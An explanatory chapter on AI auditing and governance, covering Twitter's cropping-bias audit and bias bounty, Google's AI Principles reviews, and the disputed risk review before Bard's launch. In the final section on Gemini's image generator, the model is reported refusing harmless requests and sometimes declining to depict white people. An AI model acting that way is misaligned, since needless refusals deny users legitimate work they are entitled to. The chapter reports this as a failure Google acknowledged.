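The auditors, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, published their work in the research paper *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used 4,073 photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records many people's gender and ethnic group. They preferred these labels to a model's guesses, which might be wrong more often for some groups than for others. They compared 621 pictures of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men.

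For each of the six pairs of groups, the auditors drew one picture at random from each group, joined the two side by side and ran the model. They counted the group whose picture contained the most salient point as favoured. They did this 10,000 times per pair, for a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin accounts only for random variation in which pictures were drawn, not for any difference between the photographs used, such as the 213 of famous white women, and those people post on Twitter.

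The standard was demographic parity, which here means that the model should choose both groups about equally often. Group *a* suffers a disparate impact, compared with group *b*, if

P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = b) ≤ 1 − ε

R = 1 means that the most salient point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is how much inequality the auditor will tolerate. White women had the most salient point in 63.5% of draws against Black men, so the ratio for Black men is 36.5 / 63.5, or 0.57. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), Twitter summarised the other main results as distances from an even split, which give the shares and ratios below.

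| Groups compared | Favoured group | Share of draws | Ratio for the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The audit confirmed users' complaints about racial bias, but found a smaller effect than the viral examples suggested. Some users had also posted cases in which the model chose men over women, but the audit found that it favored women. A few examples can reveal a bias without showing how common it is or which group it favors.

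Yee and colleagues did not choose a value for the threshold ε. At 0.2, the gaps between women and men and between white and Black women would have counted as disparate impacts, but the overall gap between white and Black people would not. Auditors who use SMACTR face the same problem of setting a threshold.

The auditors also looked for causes. Scaling all the pictures to the same height made no real difference. When they scored each picture separately and then compared the scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the model favoured Black faces. The race gap therefore depended partly on what else was in the image. One possible explanation is that many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In an informal test of 92 pairs on a white background, the model had favoured Black faces.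 Yee and colleagues called the background explanation speculative and said it would not excuse the result. They did not examine whether the eye-tracking data were biased.

Part of the problem was that the algorithm always chose the highest-scoring point, which the auditors called "argmax bias". Several faces in a group photo may have almost the same score, but the algorithm always chooses the one slightly ahead, so if thousands of people share the photo, they all see the same crop. In a picture from the VentureBeat article, moving from the highest-scoring point to the second-highest shifted the crop from the bottom of the image to the top.

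### The check for crops centred on bodies

Users had also complained that previews sometimes showed a woman's chest or legs instead of her face. To check this, Yee and colleagues picked 100 tall pictures of women and 100 of men, all with more than one region that the model had rated as salient. At most three crops per gender missed the head, and those centred on things such as the number on a sports shirt. The auditors therefore found no sign that the model had learned to centre crops on women's bodies, though they described the analysis as preliminary.

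An external audit found a far higher figure. For *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane collected 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, all with logos in the background. Twitter's model produced body-centred crops for 138 of them, or 41%. Logos and accessories drew the focal point away from the face, just as Twitter's auditors had noticed with the shirt numbers. Google's and Apple's cropping tools almost always kept the face in these pictures, but the researchers warned against concluding that they were better in general.

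Neither 3% nor 41% is the rate for Twitter as a whole. Both groups of auditors chose tall pictures, and the insiders also required more than one salient region. Both criteria made a crop away from the head more likely. The outsiders narrowed their sample further, to full-length pictures with logos in the background, where they expected the failure. The insiders had found the right cause but did not look for the kind of photo in which it mattered most. Knowing that the model favored a sponsor's logo does little to lessen the harm to a woman photographed at an awards ceremony.

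### Why equal treatment would not have been enough

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the model until it favored each group in half the comparisons would leave the main harm in place. They were concerned with representational harm, which means depicting people in a way that reinforces a group's subordination, for instance by stereotyping the group or leaving it out.

Whether a crop does this depends on the context. Suppose a photo shows one lighter-skinned and one darker-skinned person. If the caption is about software engineers, cropping out the darker-skinned person hides someone who deserves credit. If the caption is about criminals, showing only the darker-skinned person is more harmful. The model does not have this context, and demographic parity treats the two crops alike. Likewise, viewers who see a woman's body without her head do not know that the number on her shirt caused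 the crop.

The auditors also questioned the assumption that every picture has a best crop that a model can predict from eye movements. The person posting a photo may want to highlight something most people would not look at first.

Yee and colleagues compared several alternatives. The software could choose the focal point at random, favouring points with higher scores, but then the same photo might look different each time. It could average the highest-scoring points, at the risk of centring on the empty space between two faces. Users could pick from a few suggested points or set their own, which takes effort with every photo. Showing the whole picture requires no model, though very long or wide images become hard to read. The researchers thought it ideal to remove cropping where possible, and recommended studies with users from marginalised groups to resolve the remaining questions.

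This argument works well for photo previews, because Twitter had a simple alternative to the model. It is harder to apply to search engines, where a person or an algorithm has to decide the order of the results.

### What Twitter changed, and when

In March 2021, Twitter began testing full-size photo previews with a small group of users, and in May it extended them to everyone on its mobile apps. The change applied to photos of standard proportions, and users could also see how a photo would look before posting it. In September 2021, a company spokesperson told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that decommissioning the algorithm was still "a work in progress" and had not yet reached the website.

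On 1 October 2020, while the further analysis was still under way, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to show users how their images would appear. Public complaints are a more likely cause of that promise than the audit team's finding of racial bias, to which Gizmodo (2022) credited the change. The audit confirmed the problem and gave Twitter a reason, independent of the size of the gaps, to keep its promise.

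Twitter also gave up little by making the change. It lost uniform photo sizes and some screen space, but it did not lose a paying customer or have to cancel a launch. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the company would have done if its auditors had found a similar fault in its ad-selection system.

The auditors were not entirely separate from the people who built Twitter's models. Kyra Yee and Tao Tantipongpipat belonged to the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, but Shubhanshu Mishra came from a research group that improved the company's models. Publishing the code as well as the results partly makes up for this lack of separation, because outsiders could check the work.

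### The bias bounty

Software companies often pay outsiders to report security flaws. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, META ran a similar competition for finding harms caused by the cropping model, with prizes from $500 to $3,500. Chowdhury had the idea, and the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, approved it. According to Tech Brew, Twitter's earlier release of the model's code helped by easing worries about trade secrets. Twitter's head of security was one of the four judges.

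The entries widened the audit well beyond race and gender, as the company recounts in Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*:

- The winner altered faces and showed that the model preferred them slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine.
- The second-placed entry found that the model rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures. It also examined group photos that included people with disabilities.
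- The third found that, in memes, the model favoured English text over Arabic.
- Another prize-winner showed a preference for emojis with lighter skin.
- The last showed that users could avoid the crop by adding a simple border to the image.

META's staff had less than 48 hours to grade the entries, and scoring was difficult because people disagree about what counts as harm. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scoring system but argued that giving extra points for harms that affect more people would discourage work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst effects.

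Some of the publicity was unwelcome. NBC News ran a headline calling the algorithm ageist, ableist and Islamophobic as well as racist. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the openness but judged that the bounty fell far short of dealing with the harms of biased algorithms. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* that the bounty inspired OpenAI's contest for feedback on ChatGPT.

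### The end of the audit team

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and within about a week the company dismissed nearly all of META. Kristian Lum, one of its researchers, wrote that the whole team "minus one" had gone. Chowdhury posted a picture suggesting that she had lost access to her work email. Gizmodo, which collected these statements, got no immediate reply from Twitter. Gizmodo describes the dismissals as the start of the mass layoffs, whereas Fortune (2023) places them a few days earlier. Former employees said the team had been working on new research into political bias.

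The dismissals showed how much the team's work had depended on the previous executives, who had approved the bounty and allowed the results to be published. Musk may not have been punishing the team for its findings, since reports at the time suggested that Twitter would cut about half of its roughly 7,500 jobs. After the competition, Twitter had promised to use the scoring system in its own risk assessments of models, but it is unclear who would have done this with only one member of the team left.

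## How Google reviews AI products under its AI Principles

Google has reviewed its AI projects against a published set of ethical principles since 2018. It publishes yearly accounts of these reviews, which have covered hundreds of projects a year, but usually says little about any one project, whereas Twitter's researchers documented a single audit in detail.

### The Principles of 2018

The original Principles had two parts, which Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) prints in full. Seven objectives stated what AI should do: benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that fit the other principles. Google also listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

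- technologies that are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The objectives can conflict. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) gives the example of a team that should collect little personal data but may need such data to make sure its product is fair to different groups. Reviewers therefore had to weigh objectives against each other. The list of exclusions was supposed to be firmer, and it ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. Only the item on overall harm allowed weighing, since Google would still proceed with a risky technology if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

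### From request to decision

In December 2018, Google described three groups that would apply the Principles. A Responsible Innovation team ran the process day to day and made the first assessment of each project. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, gave technical advice. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, especially those that affected several products.

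The Responsible Innovation team started with about six full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*. By 2021, the executive council was called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), and its rotating members were leaders from product, research and business. Health and Google Cloud had their own review committees.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page outline, divides a review into four steps:

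1. **Intake.** A team asks for advice, or the reviewers pick out a project from a list of upcoming papers and products. They decide which principles apply.
2. **Analysis.** The reviewers estimate the possible benefits and harms, consult specialists and look for precedents in earlier cases.
3. **Adjustment.** They recommend tests and safeguards, and the team changes the project.
4. **Decision.** The reviewers decide whether Google should pursue the application. If several products might be affected, the executive council decides.

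Precedents mattered because the Principles were so general. For example, a group of Google researchers wrote a paper on a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from little data. The system could help people who had lost their voices, but someone might also use it to impersonate another person. The reviewers found the paper acceptable, partly because the system needed better recordings than an impersonator could easily find online. Google decided not to release the code for building such models from arbitrary recordings. Reviewers later escalated several other text-to-speech projects to the council, which made it company-wide policy not to open-source the models, so later reviewers didn't have to decide the question again.

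Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explains a new method for rating risks that the central team adopted that year. Reviewers consider how severe, likely and frequent a harm would be, which is close to the FMEA formula without the detection score. They start with the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. They also consider the harm of not launching, for instance if patients would go without a useful diagnostic tool. Considering this is reasonable for medicine, but almost any product team can argue that its users would be worse off without the product.

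Google's descriptions differ on how much authority the reviewers had. In the one-page outline, they decide whether to pursue a project. In the 2022 report, they give "launch guidance", which can be an approval, an approval with recommendations or a call for more thorough changes. Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020) covers a press briefing at which Google representatives said that the company's fairness experts gave advice and product teams then decided "whether and how" to carry out AI Principles processes.

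### Which reviews were compulsory

Any Google employee could request a review of a new product, research paper or partnership. The central team also searched the list of planned projects for higher-risk ones. This was a useful safeguard because a team that had not noticed a problem, or did not want to hear about it, was unlikely to request a review. Google hasn't published how many projects the search caught. In its 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, Google still wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch.

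*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), an April 2023 Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, cited two employees who said that ethics reviews of products and features were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud's reviews of products and customer deals. AI research in delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features or children also had to go through a "sensitive topics" review by the Responsible Innovation team. A Google spokesperson said the company was still investing in the teams that applied the Principles, but the reply Bloomberg quoted did not address whether reviews were voluntary.

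The employees' description fits Google's own wording fairly well. There was at least one more exception on paper, because the ATRC had ruled in 2021 that Google should not launch any large language model without a full AI Principles review. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reported that the company reviewed all generative AI projects, so it may have tightened its practice after the employees spoke to Bloomberg. Even when a review was required, its findings did not necessarily decide whether a product launched, as Google's 2023 release of the chatbot Bard showed.

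| Review | Who decided or carried it out | Was it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles review of a product | Central reviewers, or the ATRC in hard cases | Mostly not, according to two employees in April 2023 |
| AI Principles review of a large language model before launch | Central reviewers or the ATRC | Yes, under the ATRC's 2021 ruling |
| "Sensitive topics" review of research | Responsible Innovation team | Yes, according to Bloomberg |
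| Google Cloud product review | Cloud's product committee | Yes, according to Bloomberg |
| Google Cloud deal review | Four senior executives | Yes, according to Bloomberg |
| Privacy review | Privacy Advisory Council | Google stated that the council reviewed all projects |

### Google Cloud's two committees

Google Cloud sells computing services and AI to other organisations, so it has to consider what a customer will do with a model as well as how the model works. It set up one committee for products and another for deals.

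The product committee reviewed the products Cloud's engineers were building. Its members assessed the possible benefits and harms under each principle, discussed them in a live meeting and agreed on a plan to make the product comply with the principles. In 2018, Cloud's product reviewers proposed that Google not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and the executive council agreed.

The deal committee reviewed custom AI projects for individual customers early in negotiations. Its four members, all senior executives from different parts of the business, could decide only if they all agreed. Otherwise, they could escalate the case. The rule made it difficult to approve or refuse a controversial deal quietly. Both committees turned down work on lending.

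Google Cloud probably found it easier to make reviews compulsory because every custom deal has a named customer, a stated purpose and a contract. A small change to a consumer app may have none of these. The reviewers could also write restrictions into the contract, which let Google enforce them after the sale.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI research team, which was separate from the Responsible Innovation team. Gebru and Mitchell's dispute with the company was about research, not a product launch. But more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that losing them was a turning point for AI ethics at Google.

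Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reports that Google terminated Gebru and Mitchell after a disagreement over their paper on large language models, and notes that Google disputes this account. Gebru said that Google fired her in December 2020, whereas the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Its 2021 progress report said only that "a prominent researcher left".

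Google afterwards revised its process for reviewing research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, and assigned human resources specialists to some sensitive employee departures. It also brought dozens of research and technical teams together under Marian Croak, an engineering executive who promised to double the number of AI ethics staff.

It is hard to tell whether she succeeded. In late 2021 Google described her organisation as "growing to 200 experts", and in 2022 it counted more than 200 full-time employees across the company working on responsible AI practices. Those figures may cover different groups, and neither has a starting number to compare it with. Some former team members told Tech Brew in June 2022 that they had seen little progress. The responsible-AI team then lost at least three people in the January 2023 layoffs, including its head of governance and programs.

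The effect on the remaining staff is even harder to measure. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former Google researcher who later joined the institute Gebru founded, called it "a scary time" and said that ethics staff were hired to say when a product was not ready. Another former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness and that doing such work had hurt the employee's performance review. These accounts come from a few people, some of them critics of the company, but reviewers with such fears may well soften their findings.

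### Moving and splitting the review teams

Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022 and presented the move as a sign that its governance was maturing. In 2023 it started to merge AI reviews into enterprise risk management, its general system for tracking risks to the business. It planned to use this system for "first-line reviews" of AI issues. If Google uses "first line" as the three lines model does, the people who build a product would do more of the early checks themselves.

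This can work well when the rules are clear, such as a requirement that every image generator add a watermark. It is riskier when someone has to notice a new kind of harm, because the central team had more practice at that and had no product to launch.

Wired reported in January 2024 that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published in May, described a wider reorganisation. In April, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, which builds its main models. It also moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust & Safety, the central department that deals with abuse and harmful content. Google said it wanted clearer accountability and a closer connection to the people who build the models.

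A reviewer who works next to the model builders may hear about a problem months earlier than one who works apart from them, but she may also depend on the executives who want to release the model. Google doesn't say in its account whether the moved reviewers kept a separate way to raise objections.

The split still seems to shape the company's governance. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), which announces the latest progress report, carries the names of a vice-president of Trust & Safety and a vice-president of responsibility at Google DeepMind.

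### The 2025 revision of the Principles

In February 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives with three broad themes: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), issued the same month, says that AI has become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that the new Principles reflect what the company is learning. That is a reason to update the Principles, but it does not explain why Google dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance.

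Google's new *AI Principles* center on pursuing AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks. They also commit the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Suppose a defence ministry asks Google Cloud for software that selects targets for missiles. Under the old list, a reviewer could recommend refusing the request, whatever its benefits, by showing that the software's main purpose was to cause or directly facilitate injury. Under the new Principles, she would have to argue that the benefits to national security do not substantially outweigh the risks, or that the human oversight is not appropriate. An executive could disagree with her on both points without breaking a published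 rule.

The old rules also left some room for change and interpretation, since Google had always noted that the list might evolve, and phrases such as "internationally accepted norms" are hard to apply. In 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing guidelines for the surveillance exclusion. Reviewers asked what the technology was for, who would use it and which safeguards would reduce the harm. An acceptable use had to be at least legitimate, legal, necessary and proportionate. The reviewers applied these guidelines to Dynamic World, a data set that tracks land use from satellite images, and found that its social benefit outweighed the possible harm.

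Reviewers could still ask the same questions under the new Principles, which refer to human rights, but it is unclear whether they do. Google no longer promises to refuse a product that fails those questions. For most products the revision probably matters less, because the first objective had included weighing benefits against risks since 2018.

### Launch reviews in 2026

Google currently reviews models separately from the applications that use them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of models. Applications go through the company's launch software and through risk reviews by a central group of experts. Several other forums at Google review launches of particular kinds of application.

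Reviewing both the model and the application makes sense because a model that is safe enough for programmers may need further restrictions in an app for children. The requirements therefore vary with the product and its users. For example, an application that generates audio and video must include a robust way of identifying its output, such as Google's SynthID watermark. A reviewer can check whether the application meets this requirement much as an auditor would.

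The 2025 report describes most clearly who makes launch decisions. Executives with expertise in responsible AI make them after examining the test results, safeguards and risks. Google does not name these executives or explain what happens when an expert reviewer disagrees with them.

Google now says that its AI launches "undergo expert reviews", which suggests that teams no longer choose whether to have one. That would improve on the voluntary system that employees described in 2023. Scrutiny still varies, because an initial risk assessment picks out the applications that need special tests and controls. A mistake at that stage could leave a risky product with only the standard checks.

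For the most severe risks, reviewers have a more specific standard than the Principles. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. They cover dangers such as cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation of users. When Google released its Gemini 3 model, it published a report on how it had tested the model against these thresholds and why it judged the release safe. Outside organisations, including Apollo Research, had also assessed the model. There is no comparable public threshold for a product that works less well for one group of users than another.

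The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors, is the most senior body in the 2026 report, but it does not approve launches. It advises management and the board on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A dispute about an upcoming product would therefore normally go to another body.

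It is unclear who would settle such a dispute. The ATRC used to settle hard cases, but Google did not list it among the governance forums it described in 2026. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council in connection with robots. This may be the council of senior experts that Google says gave feedback on the risk assessment for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules, before its release in 2024. Google does not say whether those experts could have stopped the release.

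### Counts of reviews and refusals

Google has published figures on its reviews in some years but not others. The table summarizes its accounts of the review process.

| Published | Reviews | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | More than 100 in six months | "A small number" of product uses put on hold |
| 2019 report | "Hundreds" of projects in a year | No number |
| 2020 report | "Hundreds" of projects since the last report | No number |
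| 2021 report | No total | No total, though Cloud declined "many" lending deals |
| 2022 post | "Thousands" since 2019 | No number |
| 2022 report | "Hundreds" by the central team that year | No number |
| 2023 report | More than 500 that year | No number |
| 2024 paper | No number | No number |
| 2025 report | No number | No number |
| 2026 report | No number | No number |

The figures are hard to reconcile. Google reported in 2023 that it had more than doubled its reviews, to more than 500, so it had probably carried out around 250 in 2022. It also claimed thousands of reviews over a period of less than four years, but at 250 a year it would need eight years to reach even 2,000. One figure may include reviews by Cloud and other product areas that the other leaves out.

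Outsiders could learn little about how strict the reviews were, even from a reliable count of them. In 2022 Google wrote that it approved the majority of reviews for launch if teams followed the reviewers' suggestions. "The majority" could be anywhere from 51% to 99%. Google also doesn't report how many AI products it launched each year, so outsiders can't calculate what share it reviewed.

According to recent reports, Google's content red team, whose members try to provoke harmful output, had completed more than 150 exercises by February 2025 and carried out more than 350 in 2025 alone. These tests probably catch many faults. But Google could run any number of tests and still launch every product on schedule, so the figures don't show how many launches it delayed or refused.

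The examples Google gives have also changed. In 2022 it said it had not released its image generator Imagen, partly because the model favoured lighter skin and reproduced gender stereotypes about jobs. Case studies in the 2026 report, such as those on Gemini 3 and flood forecasting, describe products that Google released, so readers learn more about its safeguards than about how it decides not to release a product.

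Outsiders who suspect a failure therefore have little evidence to go on. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) argues that Google has not implemented the Principles successfully. It cites an August 2023 New York Times report about a project in which generative AI would perform at least 21 kinds of tasks, including giving life advice. The project was sensitive, but its existence does not show that Google skipped or ignored a review. To find out, the investors would need to know whether and when reviewers examined the project, and what they concluded.

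## Google's launch of Bard and the risk review before it

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Earlier that month, two of Google's AI product reviewers had recommended blocking the release. Outsiders know more about this review than about almost any other at the company, because reporters spoke to employees and saw internal documents.

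Most of the evidence comes from two articles published in April 2023. One, by Bloomberg and republished by Insurance Journal, draws on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. The other, by The New York Times, draws on accounts from 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and also appeared in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. The people who described the dispute over the review were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both news organisations, so the two articles may not be independent.

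### From the "code red" to the release

Google had already built a similar chatbot, Meena, which it announced in 2020 but did not release. Three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that the company considered it too risky. After ChatGPT came out, Google could lose its lead in search by being that cautious.

On 22 December 2022, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* relayed a New York Times report about alarm inside Google. Management had declared a "code red", roughly a call for all hands on deck. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, chief executive Sundar Pichai upended the work of numerous groups, and Google reassigned departments to develop and release AI products. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself, but Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny that someone had.

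Employees told Bloomberg that the leadership's appetite for risk changed that December. Google's leaders decided that if the company called new products "experiments", the public might forgive their faults.

The pressure also reached the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), the group of executives who decided the hardest AI Principles cases. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told research and safety executives on the council that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. This account comes from a recording of Jen Gennai, director of the Responsible Innovation group, describing the meeting to her staff. She recalled Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

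Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and the first demonstration went wrong. A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". Also in February, another employee wrote in an internal message group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple facts.

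Google also asked employees to try Bard shortly before the release. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Gennai's team had already documented wider concerns about chatbots, including that they could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them or help people carry out mass harassment online.

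### What the launch scores could mean

Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release, according to Bloomberg. In December 2022, Gennai discussed these scores with the Responsible Innovation group and suggested that faster releases might require compromises. Engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not need 99%. "We might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", she said, and that could be enough for a launch.

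Google has not published how it calculates the scores, so they are not evidence that it would accept a biased answer in every fifth or sixth conversation. A score of 85% could mean that the product gave acceptable answers to 850 of 1,000 test prompts. It could also mean that the team had finished 17 of 20 required tasks, in which case how much the score mattered would depend on which three remained.

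Even if the score is a share of test prompts, it depends heavily on who chose them. Suppose a chatbot gives a biased answer to 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of prompts that testers wrote to provoke bias. With equal numbers of each, it would score

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60% = 79%

If only a tenth of the prompts were provocative, the same chatbot would score

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

The first test would put it just below Gennai's range and the second well above it.

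Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. A chatbot that fails on 1% of child-safety prompts still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 in a test, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. After launch, millions of people would give it prompts that nobody had tested.

Different thresholds for different harms can be sensible, and Gennai's "or something" suggests she was estimating aloud, not setting a rule. Her remarks are still evidence of launch pressure, because she cited the pace of releases as the reason for accepting less. She told the reviewers this about three months before two of them assessed Bard. Neither article gives Bard's actual scores.

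### The dispute over the reviewers' document

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. Gennai and anonymous sources disagree about what she did with it. Her statements here come from Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023) and both newspaper accounts.

| Question | People familiar with the process | Gennai |
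|---|---|---|
| What could the reviewers recommend? | They recommended blocking the release, because Bard was not ready despite its safeguards | Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed |
| How did she change the document? | She took out the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks | She corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms |
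| Who made the decision? | She overruled the evaluation | Senior leaders in product, research and business decided, after she escalated the analysis to them |

The two versions overlap more than the headlines suggested. Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document. In her published replies, she did not deny removing the recommendation and explained why it did not belong there. Both descriptions of her edits could also be true if she added new risks while describing the existing ones as less serious.

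In Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*, published after Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, an anonymous former high-level employee alleged that the reviewers had called the model unsafe and that Gennai edited their responses before passing them to the leadership. According to the article, Gennai defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that demos did not normally go through the same review steps, which the source rejected with an expletive.

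The source also claimed that employees had asked to examine Bard's data because some early results worried them, and that Google refused because it was losing to ChatGPT. The source described a disorderly review system in which staff assigned cases through an online form known as CHAOS, with no alerts and usually no deadlines, and some reviewers had no technical background. Reviewers could request that the fairness team test a product, but the product team could refuse.

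Google replied that these were "old claims" from a single former employee and an inaccurate picture of how it launches AI products. That is a fair reason for caution about details that only this source provides. It is a weaker answer to the allegation of editing, which two people had made to The New York Times in 2023, although the Fox source may be one of them. The source's most sweeping claim, that Google stopped caring about fairness altogether, fits poorly with the failure that prompted the article, because Gemini's image generator had gone wrong partly as a result of Google tuning it to show a range of people.

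### Overruling a review or accepting a risk

Bloomberg wrote that Gennai overruled the evaluation, but deciding what the document should say was separate from deciding whether to release Bard. If the anonymous sources are right, Gennai overruled her reviewers on the document's content. By her own account, the senior leaders made the release decision.

Senior executives normally decide whether to accept the remaining risks, and the group Gennai described has similar membership to the ATRC, though she did not name the council in her statement. The leaders overruled the review through the proper channel if they read that two specialists wanted to block Bard and released it anyway, but if they read only Gennai's version, they accepted a risk without knowing how strongly her reviewers objected.

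The leaders must have known about many of the risks, because Gennai's team had documented the dangers of chatbots and thousands of people had seen the plea not to launch. But they may not have known that the two people assigned to review Bard thought its safeguards were inadequate. This matters because an executive can treat a list of risks as something to manage, but needs a reason to override a recommendation to stop. The two versions of the document and a record of what the leaders received would settle whether they knew, but Google has not published them.

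Gennai's argument that reviewers should not recommend for or against an experiment is hard to reconcile with Google's published procedures. Under the company's one-page outline, a review ended with a decision on whether to go ahead, and the ATRC's 2021 ruling required a full review of any large language model. Google may have had an internal exception for experiments, but it has not described one in its public accounts of the process.

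Walker's instructions would have put even a properly informed council under pressure. They make the decision weaker evidence that the executives weighed the risks with an open mind. They do not make it improper, because setting priorities is a chief executive's job.

Google had arguments for releasing Bard. Some employees believed the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others thought a new technology improves faster once the public can use it and send feedback. But staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had been told not to get in the way of the generative AI tools, and some had come to think speaking up was futile. Such discouragement could affect later reviews more than the handling of one document, since a reviewer who expects to be overruled may not write the recommendation at all.

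### Whether the review won any changes

The senior leaders approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, "enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers", according to Gennai. Google told The New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. If so, the reviewers secured some restrictions even though their main recommendation was rejected.

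The evidence for this is weakest for the "experiment" label, because employees said that Google's leaders had settled on it in December, three months before the evaluation. Neither a label nor a disclaimer helps a diver who is given bad advice unless it leads the diver to check the answer elsewhere.

Limited access meant that fewer people could receive a harmful answer while Google looked for faults. Google told Business Insider that commentators and users widely recognised it had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits". Neither Google nor Gennai has shown that Google would have opened Bard to everyone if the reviewers had not objected.

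The guardrails are the hardest to assess. The reviewers had already taken some safeguards into account when they judged Bard unready, but the word "enhanced" suggests that Google strengthened them afterwards. In Fortune (2023), a reporter who tested Bard a few days after its release found it tamer than Microsoft's Bing chatbot and saw none of Bing's disturbing behaviour. One conversation can show that some guardrails worked, but not when Google added them or whether they fixed the faults the reviewers had found.

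### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to the same chatbot, and within three weeks it had to stop the tool from making pictures of people. Users had asked for Vikings, Nazis and the Pope and received images of women or people of colour. The chatbot sometimes declined to depict white people.

Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice-president, explained what had happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for instance, would not produce only one ethnic group. It had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

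This was a different kind of failure from Bard's. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses ‘unacceptable,’ promises fix* (2024), Bloomberg's sources said that the feature had gone through multiple internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. No team could test them all, but this failure was probably foreseeable. Anyone who analysed the tuning itself for possible failures, as SMACTR's auditors would, might have asked how it would change a picture of a medieval pope.

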